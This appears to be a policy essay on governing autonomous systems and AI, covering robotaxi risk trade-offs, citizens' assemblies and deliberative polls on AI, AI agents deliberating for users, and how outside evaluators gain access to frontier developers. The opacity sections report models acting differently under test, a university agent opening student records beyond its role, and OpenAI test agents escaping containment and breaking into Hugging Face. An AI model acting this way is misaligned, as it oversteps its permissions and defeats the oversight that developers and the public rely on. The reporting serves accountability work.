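The best argument against strict limits is that delay can kill people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared three policies for allowing driverless cars in the United States. One allowed them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in almost every future the researchers modelled, and in some the difference exceeded half a million lives over several decades.

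Driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers start saving lives at once, because each mile they drive replaces a more dangerous one. The cars also improve with experience, so deploying them early can make them very safe sooner. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it came out before any driverless taxi service had opened to the general public and had to assume how fast the cars would improve.

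The argument weakens when nobody knows whether the cars are safer. Suppose the fleet that drives 12 million miles a year were in a snowy city, with an 80% chance of matching Waymo's record and preventing 2.4 serious crashes a year, and a 20% chance that snow would make it twice as dangerous as human drivers and add about 2.6. A year of testing before launch would reveal which is true, but the city would give up an expected 1.9 prevented crashes. Launching now would risk an expected 0.5 extra crashes for every year the dangerous fleet kept running. Testing first is therefore better only if the city would otherwise take more than about three and a half years to notice the problem and stop the cars.

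The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a city with good crash data and the power to suspend a permit can justify starting earlier than one without them. Public anger also matters, because an early launch that ends in a shocking crash may set the technology back for years. A model based only on miles and deaths leaves out this risk.

Supporters of frontier AI make a similar argument about medicine. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. If a more capable model would bring a cure forward by a year, then during a year's pause patients would die who could have been cured. Those deaths should count in the decision, but they are much harder to estimate than the lives saved by a taxi fleet with a known crash rate. Regulators can also sometimes separate the benefit from the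 risk, for example by letting hospitals and laboratories use a model before the public can.

### Where averages mislead

All the calculations about delay add up expected deaths. This works fairly well when accidents are small, separate and frequent enough to learn from, but it fails when the harm is irreversible. If a robotaxi's software is bad at spotting cyclists, the first few crashes will lead to an investigation and a repair. But if a frontier model helps someone release a deadly engineered virus, people may learn what went wrong too late for a repair to help.

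A clean record is also poor evidence against rare disasters. The chemical software with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people has a 99% chance of getting through its first ten years without a disaster. If it does, its average toll over those years will be zero, and its owners will probably describe it as proven safe.

Some risk analysts argue that a hundred deaths spread across a hundred places are as bad as a hundred deaths in one place, so a government that spends extra to prevent large disasters will save fewer people overall. This argument is fair for a plane crash, but much less persuasive for a disaster large enough to destroy the hospitals, food supplies and governments that people need to recover, because the initial death toll then leaves out most of the harm, and at the extreme nobody would survive to recover.

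Averages also hide harm that falls on a few people. Suppose a robotaxi fleet cuts a city's yearly injury crashes from 18 to 3, but crashes that injure cyclists rise from 1 to 2. The company would meet a single target for all road users even though the danger to cyclists had doubled. A separate limit for cyclists would make the company find out why and perhaps reroute its cars.

If every group has its own limit, one small group could block a change that would save many lives. A city could handle this by treating harms differently depending on whether they can be compensated. It might accept that a driver will lose fares if the company or the public makes up the loss. But because no payment can make up for a cyclist's death, it should refuse to let the risk rise above what cyclists already face from human drivers, at least until the company has tried every reasonable fix.

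For a robotaxi fleet, a council or state agency could set a maximum injury rate for each group of road users, based on the rate for careful human drivers, and require any further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It could also require that no single software fault can disable the whole fleet at once. For a frontier model, a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure a chance that small. Regulators would do better to name the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and forbid deployment of any model that has them unless its developer can show that the safeguards work.

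## Bringing a representative public into the decision

A council that sets a maximum injury rate for cyclists needs to know how much danger its residents are willing to accept. It can't talk to all of them, and those who volunteer their views are rarely typical. An ordinary opinion poll reaches a more representative group, but it mostly records what people think before they have studied the subject.

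### Four methods compared

| Method | Who takes part | Each person's time | Main costs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Anyone who turns up | An evening | Staff time | Individual statements |
| Referendum | Any voter who wants to | Minutes, plus any reading | Running the ballot; campaign spending | A yes or no, which may be binding |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often a few hundred people | Usually a day or a weekend | Recruitment, briefings, moderators or software | Percentages before and after discussion |
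| Citizens' assembly | A few dozen residents chosen by lot | Several full days | Recruitment, pay, facilitators, rooms, childcare | Written recommendations, often with vote counts |

Hearings are cheap and quick to arrange, but they attract an unrepresentative crowd. Mackey Guenther, who used to gather comments on city planning for Edmonds, Washington, says in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* that such events often draw too many older, retired homeowners and too few younger working families. People interviewed for the *Edmonds Community Engagement Assessment Report* (2025) made a similar complaint about how the city invites people to take part.

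Hearings bring out people with a lot at stake, whom a random draw may miss. The Minneapolis council heard from a ride-hailing driver and a blind passenger. If one resident in 200 drives for a ride-hailing company, a random group of 40 residents has only about an 18% chance of including a driver. An assembly on robotaxis should therefore call drivers as witnesses instead of relying on the lottery to select them.

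A referendum is open to every voter and can bind the government, but voters can only accept or reject wording that someone else wrote. In Harwood, supporters partly blamed the measure's defeat on the ballot summary.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and means to consider an issue properly. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the questionnaire again (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026).

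Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations instead of reacting to a fixed list. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD count of 733 assemblies and similar representative deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023.

A random sample of 500 people can estimate the share of the public that holds a view to within about 4 percentage points, but a sample of 40 can be off by 15. A vote by an assembly that size is a poor measure of public opinion. The assembly is useful for the reasons its members give and the proposals that people with different views develop together.

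### The steps of an assembly

Before a city can hold an assembly on driverless taxis, someone has to write the question it will consider. "How can driverless taxis best serve our city?" assumes that the taxis are coming, while "Should the city welcome driverless taxis, refuse them or set conditions, and if so which?" leaves refusal open. In a city like San Diego, where the state decides, the honest question is what the city should ask the state to do.

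The organisers then choose members by lot, usually in two stages. They write to many randomly chosen addresses, then draw the members from the people who volunteer. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025.

| | Answered the survey | Willing and available | Took part |
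|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the right politically (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Only 2.5% of the people invited were willing to give up four days, and those volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other people who answered. The organisers partly corrected for this with a weighted lottery that gave volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection, but this can correct only for traits they measure. EPFL AI Center found that the members voted regularly and that very few were unemployed, so the assembly probably still had too few people who avoid politics. Pay and childcare help reduce this gap. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, organisers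 in Snohomish County, Washington, also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address.

Members next read a briefing. In the driverless taxi case, the company and the drivers' association could both check it before it goes out, and the briefing could include both versions of any figure they dispute. Witnesses then appear in person and take questions. Members should be able to request additional witnesses, because by the second day they often know what the organisers left out.

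Most of the work happens in small groups, where a facilitator keeps talkative members from taking over. The Swiss members agreed on their own rules on the first day, including equal speaking time. They sorted their concerns into eight groups on the second day and cut them to five on the third. On the fourth day they wrote the proposals and edited them together on a large screen, so that nobody could change the meaning afterwards.

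Members then vote, preferably in secret and with a pass mark set in advance. A high pass mark gives each recommendation more weight but also removes contested ones, which the council may most need to hear about. The report should therefore give the vote on every proposal, including those that failed.

In the last step, officials respond to the recommendations. Before the first session, they should promise in writing to answer each one by a certain date and to give reasons for any they reject.

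### Snohomish County

In 2025 the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS revealed that staff in two Washington cities, Bellingham and Everett, were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Everett is in Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, and the reports caught the attention of two county council members, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead. The council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly on the county government's own use of AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026).

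The nonprofit Civic Genius ran it over three weekends in May and June 2026, after mailing 15,000 invitations. Each member received $500 for roughly 40 hours of work, or about $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington's minimum wage. Members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and acted out scenes such as a call about a heart attack to an automated phone operator that was slow to understand. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and software that suggests questions for 911 operators to ask.

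Accounts differ on how many people took part. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. KNKX, whose reporter attended, and Mehr Demokratie both give 29. The voting results point to 29, at least for the final weekend. One proposal received 79% of the vote, which fits 23 votes out of 29 but is impossible with 40 voters, since 31 votes would be 77.5% and 32 would be 80%. New America's total of "more than 1,000 hours" also fits 29 people working 40 hours each (1,160 hours). Most likely, the organisers recruited 40 people and 29 stayed to the end. If so, more than a quarter dropped out, and the organisers should say who left, since people with weekend shifts or small children may find it hardest to stay.

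Members considered more than 50 proposals and passed 35 of them, each with at least 80% support. Among other things, they recommended that:

- a human always makes the final decision;
- staff disclose when they have used AI to answer a resident's email;
- the county clearly tells residents when they are dealing with an AI system;
- residents have legal recourse if their data leaks;
- the county sets up a human oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

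Mhindra Lukka, a member, told KNKX that the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. This is probably the most useful recommendation, because the assembly has finished and the county will keep buying software.

The proposal that got 79% was for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department or class of job. Twenty-nine people voted, and one more vote in favor would have passed it. The final report lists it among the proposals with "broad support", meaning that more than half of the members backed them. A council member who saw only the list of 35 could wrongly conclude that the members weren't very concerned about jobs.

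The assembly presented its report to the council on 8 July. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) covered the council's reception of it. Council members had told KNKX that they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law. HeraldNet had reported in January that the council would say which recommendations it planned to adopt and why, but the council seems not to have done so by early December.

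The council did act on a related matter, pausing data-centre development for at least six months to give itself time to write permanent policies (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The pause came about two weeks before the assembly delivered its report, so it can't have been a response to the report.

### Stanford's two polls on AI

Fishkin now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which held two deliberative polls on AI in the autumn of 2025. The one in October dealt with Colorado's AI law, which regulates software that makes predictions and decisions about people, in hiring or housing for example. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives the numbers:

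| | Took part | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 273 |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 |

The control group answers the same questions without deliberating. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news, deliberation accounts for about 8 points of the rise. With groups of this size, the lab can detect only fairly large effects. If it compared only the two groups' final answers, the national groups would need to differ by about 9 points, and the Colorado groups by about 18, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. Tracking how each person's answers change is more precise. The lab's summary leaves the results to a separate report and covers only the design and the topics, which included work, healthcare, housing and the duties of companies that make or use the software.

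The November poll was about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part online, and that Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners in the poll. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

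Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During deliberation they became more open to the riskier uses if there were privacy safeguards or the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

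Neither summary gives the size of these shifts, which matters to a regulator. A rise from 20% to 30% in support for agents that handle money would still leave most people opposed, while a rise from 45% to 55% would produce a majority. Earlier Stanford polls suggest that changes are often modest. Hewitt and colleagues re-examined four of them, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each, and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also found that the views of AI users and non-users generally moved closer together in a Meta-sponsored forum on chatbots.

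### The Swiss proposals

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although the English translation lists only 19. Half are meant for politicians and the rest for society at large. The members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label to certify that a human had made something. In their preamble, they summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

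Several of these are directions more than policies. A levy on lasting job losses would require working out which losses AI caused, which is difficult even with good data, as it has been for call centres. But the members had four days to cover the whole of AI, from copyright to cybercrime. The Snohomish assembly had a narrower subject and more time, and it produced rules a county could put into effect fairly quickly.

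In the exit survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. On average, they also said they had come to see AI more favourably. Learning about the subject may explain this shift, but the organiser was an AI research centre, and one of its professors gave briefings on both of the first two days. One proposal was for long-term funding of AI research at institutions including EPFL. None of this proves bias, and the members may well have been right about the funding. But when they rated EPFL's neutrality, they could judge only the arguments they had heard.

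### Whether lay people can judge AI

Critics say people picked at random don't know enough about AI to advise on it, and at the start most of them don't. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told the Snohomish members that some of them had arrived unsure what a large language model was, while others worked with AI professionally.

However, earlier studies cited by Hewitt and colleagues found that participants in deliberative polls gained knowledge. Participants' knowledge should also be compared with that of the people who would otherwise decide, few of whom are engineers. Mead told Barrett and Greene, who write about state and local government, that the members "probably know more about AI than any of the county council members" who would vote on their proposals.

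The members' questions are better evidence than Mead's praise. Al Hleileh, who runs a government technology company and spoke to the assembly, told Mehr Demokratie that officials usually ask about purchasing schedules and how to choose a vendor. The residents in the assembly asked whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. They also asked what happens to their data when a vendor changes hands, a question that users of Character.AI had reason to ask a few months later.

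The members did less well with technical thresholds. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others preferred 5%. Neither figure makes sense for every system. A translation tool that gets 5% of words slightly wrong may still be useful, but a licence-plate camera that misreads 5% of plates could send the police after many innocent drivers. The county also needs to know how often its staff make the same mistake. A county engineer could have pointed this out in a few minutes, but the county executive kept county employees off the list of speakers to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring thought they should have taken part, and this seems right, since members could have questioned them without letting them draft anything.

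Lay people are therefore well placed to say what a system must never do, who should answer for it and which risks matter most. For decisions about numbers, it works better if specialists set out a few options, with the expected consequences of each, and the members choose among them.

### Who chooses the question

A sponsor can shape an assembly's result in advance by asking how to use a technology instead of whether to use it. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the assembly would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". When members saw the list of tools already in use, one asked why they were there at all. Jessica Rhodes, a member who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental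 recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

Another member, Hillary Moralez, said she had hoped to stop the county's use of AI altogether but now understood that this was "completely not an option". Good arguments may have persuaded her, since she also came to see the value of AI for translation. But a county can decide not to use AI for a particular job, and a process that leaves members believing it can't has settled part of the question for them.

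The problem is worse when companies pay for the deliberation. Meta lists the guiding questions of the forum on agents as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Neither question prompts participants to say that agents shouldn't handle money yet. Outside experts vetted the briefing, but a balanced briefing can't correct a one-sided question. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberations that Malkin and Alnemr examine in *big tech driven deliberative projects*.

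Sponsors can reasonably reply that participants' time is limited, and that a company or a county can only act on matters within its control. Youngblood made this point about the data centres. A company that asks how to design its product may also get more usable advice than one that asks whether the product should exist. These are good reasons to keep the subject narrow, but participants can still be given the option to refuse. An assembly on AI for 911 calls could vote on "not at all" and "not until an independent test" alongside the various ways of using it. A sponsor that won't allow those options should call the exercise product research. It would also help if someone other than the sponsor wrote the question, or if members could change it by a two-thirds vote on the first day.

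### Recommendations that go nowhere

Governments can praise an assembly and then fail to act on its proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without a filter", but he rejected three of the 149 outright in 2020 and his government weakened many others. The Swiss organisers had no promise from any government, and describe their assembly's proposals as a basis for further reflection.

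Some assemblies have had a large effect. In Ireland, one recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional near-ban on abortion, and voters did so by referendum the next year. This combined the strengths of assemblies and referendums, since a small group studied the issue in depth and the whole electorate then made the decision.

A duty to respond to an assembly's recommendations is easier to defend than a duty to carry them out, although DemocracyNext cites surveys in four European countries in which most people supported making governments carry them out. In Snohomish County, that would let 24 people whom nobody elected and nobody can vote out make law for more than 800,000. Under a duty to respond, the council keeps the decision but has to explain it, and voters can judge the explanation. The duty needs a deadline, because without one a council can avoid rejecting anything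 by never replying. Ninety days would be long enough for 35 recommendations, most of which need a policy memo more than a new law.

### Speed

The Snohomish council approved the assembly in July 2025 and received the report almost exactly a year later. During that year, the county could keep adopting new tools, and frontier models improved a great deal.

But the members' own work took only about 40 hours. Most of the year went on finding an organiser, writing to residents and arranging the sessions. A county that kept a list of willing residents and a facilitator under contract could probably start within a couple of months. An online deliberative poll requires no travel or meeting rooms.

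Officials can also delay a decision to make time for an assembly. The council did not need an assembly to pause data centres, and six months would be long enough to hold one. If a deployment is easy to reverse, such as a trial of ten robotaxis, it may be better to let it begin and have the assembly decide whether to expand it. Assemblies are a poor fit for emergencies and small decisions. They make the most sense when a choice will be hard to undo and people disagree about what matters.

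### AI as an assistant to deliberation

Software could make deliberation cheaper and faster. The simplest use is to sort and summarise what people say. Pol.is, an online system, lets people vote on one another's statements and then maps the groups that tend to agree. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, goes further and drafts a statement that a whole group might accept. In a large British study, participants tended to prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. Stanford's forum on agents also used an AI-assisted platform.

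The main danger in a summary is that it leaves out an awkward minority view. Members can check for this if they see the summary next to the original comments and can correct it before they vote. Members of the Swiss assembly, which deliberated without AI, did much the same on a large screen.

A bolder idea is for each person to talk an issue through with a chatbot. To test how this affects people's views, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models popular in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Earlier Stanford polls had used the same 65 proposals, so the researchers could check whether a chat moved people in the same direction as deliberation had.

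Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, discussing policy with a chatbot tended to raise it too. This pattern did not appear among people who talked to the chatbot about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed.

But the chats did not bring people closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, barely changed (it grew by 0.03). Views also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that people talking alone with a chatbot don't have to listen to other people who disagree with them.

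The result supports using a chatbot to help members understand a briefing, but not replacing the meeting with one. The six models also had very similar effects on people's views, so if they share a slant, an organiser can't remove it by offering a choice of models.

### Agents that deliberate for people

AI can also deliberate in a person's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it has enough notes for, and writes an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks the statements, and the site uses these rankings to compare the statements in pairs and find a winner. Users can correct anything their agent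 has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions to review.

When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. They measured the similarity of opinions within each debate, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes about users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a user was interviewed on the topic. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people who completed one may have had stronger views. Still, it suggests that the agents often wrote what the underlying model tends to write, under the names of people who might disagree.

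Corrections could solve this, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the rest may have been content, and others probably never looked. In an assembly, a member who hears someone misstate her view can object immediately.

In a larger test from Google DeepMind, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent spoke for them, and in the third a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents better than the single model. The agents closed 82% of the gap in fairness ratings between the single model and taking part directly, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction. However, the people who took part directly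 were talking to four AI agents and not to other humans, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a real assembly.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing fictional people to test what gave an agent influence. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write at length, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also increased an agent's influence, as did running on certain models. An organiser could give everyone's agent the same model and instructions and shuffle the speaking order. Without such rules, the people with the best agents would have the most say, and participants would not see this advantage as they can see that of confident speakers at a hearing.

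Agents might be worth using for the hundreds of minor consultations that almost nobody answers now, where even an imperfect picture of residents' views could be better than none. They are a poor substitute for residents in decisions about acceptable risk. Much of the point of deliberation is that people may change their minds when they hear from others, and in the DeepMind study people changed their views less when an agent spoke for them. A council that uses agents should publish the agents' opinions separately from those of residents who took part in person, and should never count an agent's vote as a resident's consent.

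## Getting information about systems outsiders cannot inspect

An assembly or a council can weigh only the evidence it receives, and the company that makes an autonomous system usually holds most of the evidence about it. A system is opaque when outsiders, and sometimes its developers, cannot tell how or why it acts as it does. Opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, a law that forces a company to hand over its files does not help if the company never recorded the information.

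### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, a scholar of information technology, distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016): deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the workings of machine-learning models. Opacity now also arises because some models may behave differently when they detect a test, and because many organisations keep no record of what their systems get wrong.

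Companies keep secrets to protect an invention, to stop fraudsters from gaming a system or to avoid embarrassment. Governments keep secrets too, as the US government has about its testing of frontier models. Law handles this kind of opacity best. A council can require a vendor to accept an audit before it signs a contract, and a state can require the same before it issues a road permit. But neither has much leverage over a developer that needs nothing from it, and a company that must disclose something still chooses the wording.

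Even when documents are public, outsiders may lack the skill to understand them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to follow what the experts do. During a 1984 case about factory emissions, the US Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A council can hire an engineer, share one with its neighbours or charge the developer for one. More disclosure can make the problem worse. A recent American air-quality rule that changed a single number came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo hopes that AI will help overseers search and question such records. A council that tries this should avoid using a model from the company under review and should check the pages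 the software cites.

Even the developers of a frontier model find it hard to explain how the model works. Its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules written in code. A public body can't make developers disclose an explanation they don't have, but it can demand tests of what the system does and keep the system out of decisions that need stated reasons, such as refusing someone a benefit.

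Test results can mislead too. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. A model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. A public body can ask for records of real use and compare them with the test results, or commission tests that look like ordinary work. A disclosure rule alone won't solve this, because a developer may honestly report good results without knowing that the model acts differently outside tests.

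### The university that kept no record

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes a university that hired the author, an AI auditor, to check how well its new agent answered students' general questions about matters such as the academic calendar. August discovered that the agent had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need for its answers. The agent did nothing further with the information.

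The university's engineers learned from the access logs what had happened and fixed the fault. Nobody made an official record because no internal rule required one, nobody was responsible for tracking such events, and the engineers saw it as just another bug.

August calls this a near miss, a failure that caused no harm but could have. That may understate the problem, since a student might reasonably object to software opening her file at all. If she asked a year later whether it had, the answer would depend on whether the logs still existed and whether anyone was willing to search them. Another university considering the same product would learn nothing from the episode, and the episode also fell outside the European Union's incident-reporting duties.

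August doesn't name the university and earns a living from audits, so the story can't be used to judge how common the problem is. But August adds that most organisations have no such records to show when asked.

Record-keeping is easy to secure if the buyer plans for it early. The contract can require the operator to keep access logs for, say, two years, along with a dated list of every time the agent acts outside its role, including the cause and the repair. The clause has to be in force before launch, because a later order cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

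### What each level of access shows

Published documents show what a maker claims. A description of the university's agent would have correctly stated that its purpose was to answer general questions, without revealing the open files. But careful readers can judge whether a claim has enough evidence to support it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests.

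Testing the finished product can prove that a failure happens, but not that it never does. Someone chatting with the university's agent would probably have received correct term dates without seeing that the agent was also opening files. Testers can also miss visible failures. After 300 trials without one, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a year for an agent that answers 100,000 questions annually.

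Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing just before release is too late to catch some dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By August's account, OpenAI's own teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside found out. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

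Internal records and interviews let an examiner compare a claim with what the company knows. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but most readers would have pictured a number further from two. But records contain only what somebody chose to write down, and staff may be guarded or mistaken.

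The deepest level is the model's inner workings: its trained parameters, the activity inside it as it runs, and its raw "chain of thought", the working notes it produces before an answer. These can offer clues to why a model did something, or whether it recognised a test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw notes. However, the notes may leave out what drove an answer, and researchers can't yet read the parameters reliably, so finding no problems doesn't prove that there are none.

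Most local bodies will never need this level. Nobody had to understand the university agent's parameters, for example, to see that it shouldn't have been opening student files. A council will usually learn more from a month of a system's logs and an hour with the engineer who reads them than from its parameters.

### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. A council most needs to know the last of these. The index added questions and companies in 2025, so the fall in the average may overstate how much any one developer reduced its disclosure.

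*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them.

These figures are from before the outside evaluators arrived in late 2026. They also measure openness rather than safety, so a company could earn a high mark by describing a dangerous product thoroughly. Some indexes also depend on companies' own answers and can't be more complete than those answers are. For example, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers, OpenAI answered that government institutes and outside laboratories had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model.

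### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

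OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of the terms.

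| Arrangement | Scope | What the company can hold back | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access close to an employee's | Sensitive details, but it can't veto conclusions | METR's reports, which may state whether findings rest on redacted evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest training run of its type; METR sets priorities within it | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay | METR's findings |
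| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about models subverting control; six people for four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with an account of how redactions affected them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks; OpenAI rules on requests for more access | Confidential information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI | One report on released models; a board committee gets the full version |
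| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators differ in who pays them. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it a lot of free use of their models. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers computing, equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more than one reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

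METR's first large report from inside Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot see most of the grounds for the conclusion. It includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss.

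That table shows readers when key evidence is missing, so they can treat the conclusion as expert testimony. If the evidence were redacted without notice, the conclusion would look like a finding that anyone could check.

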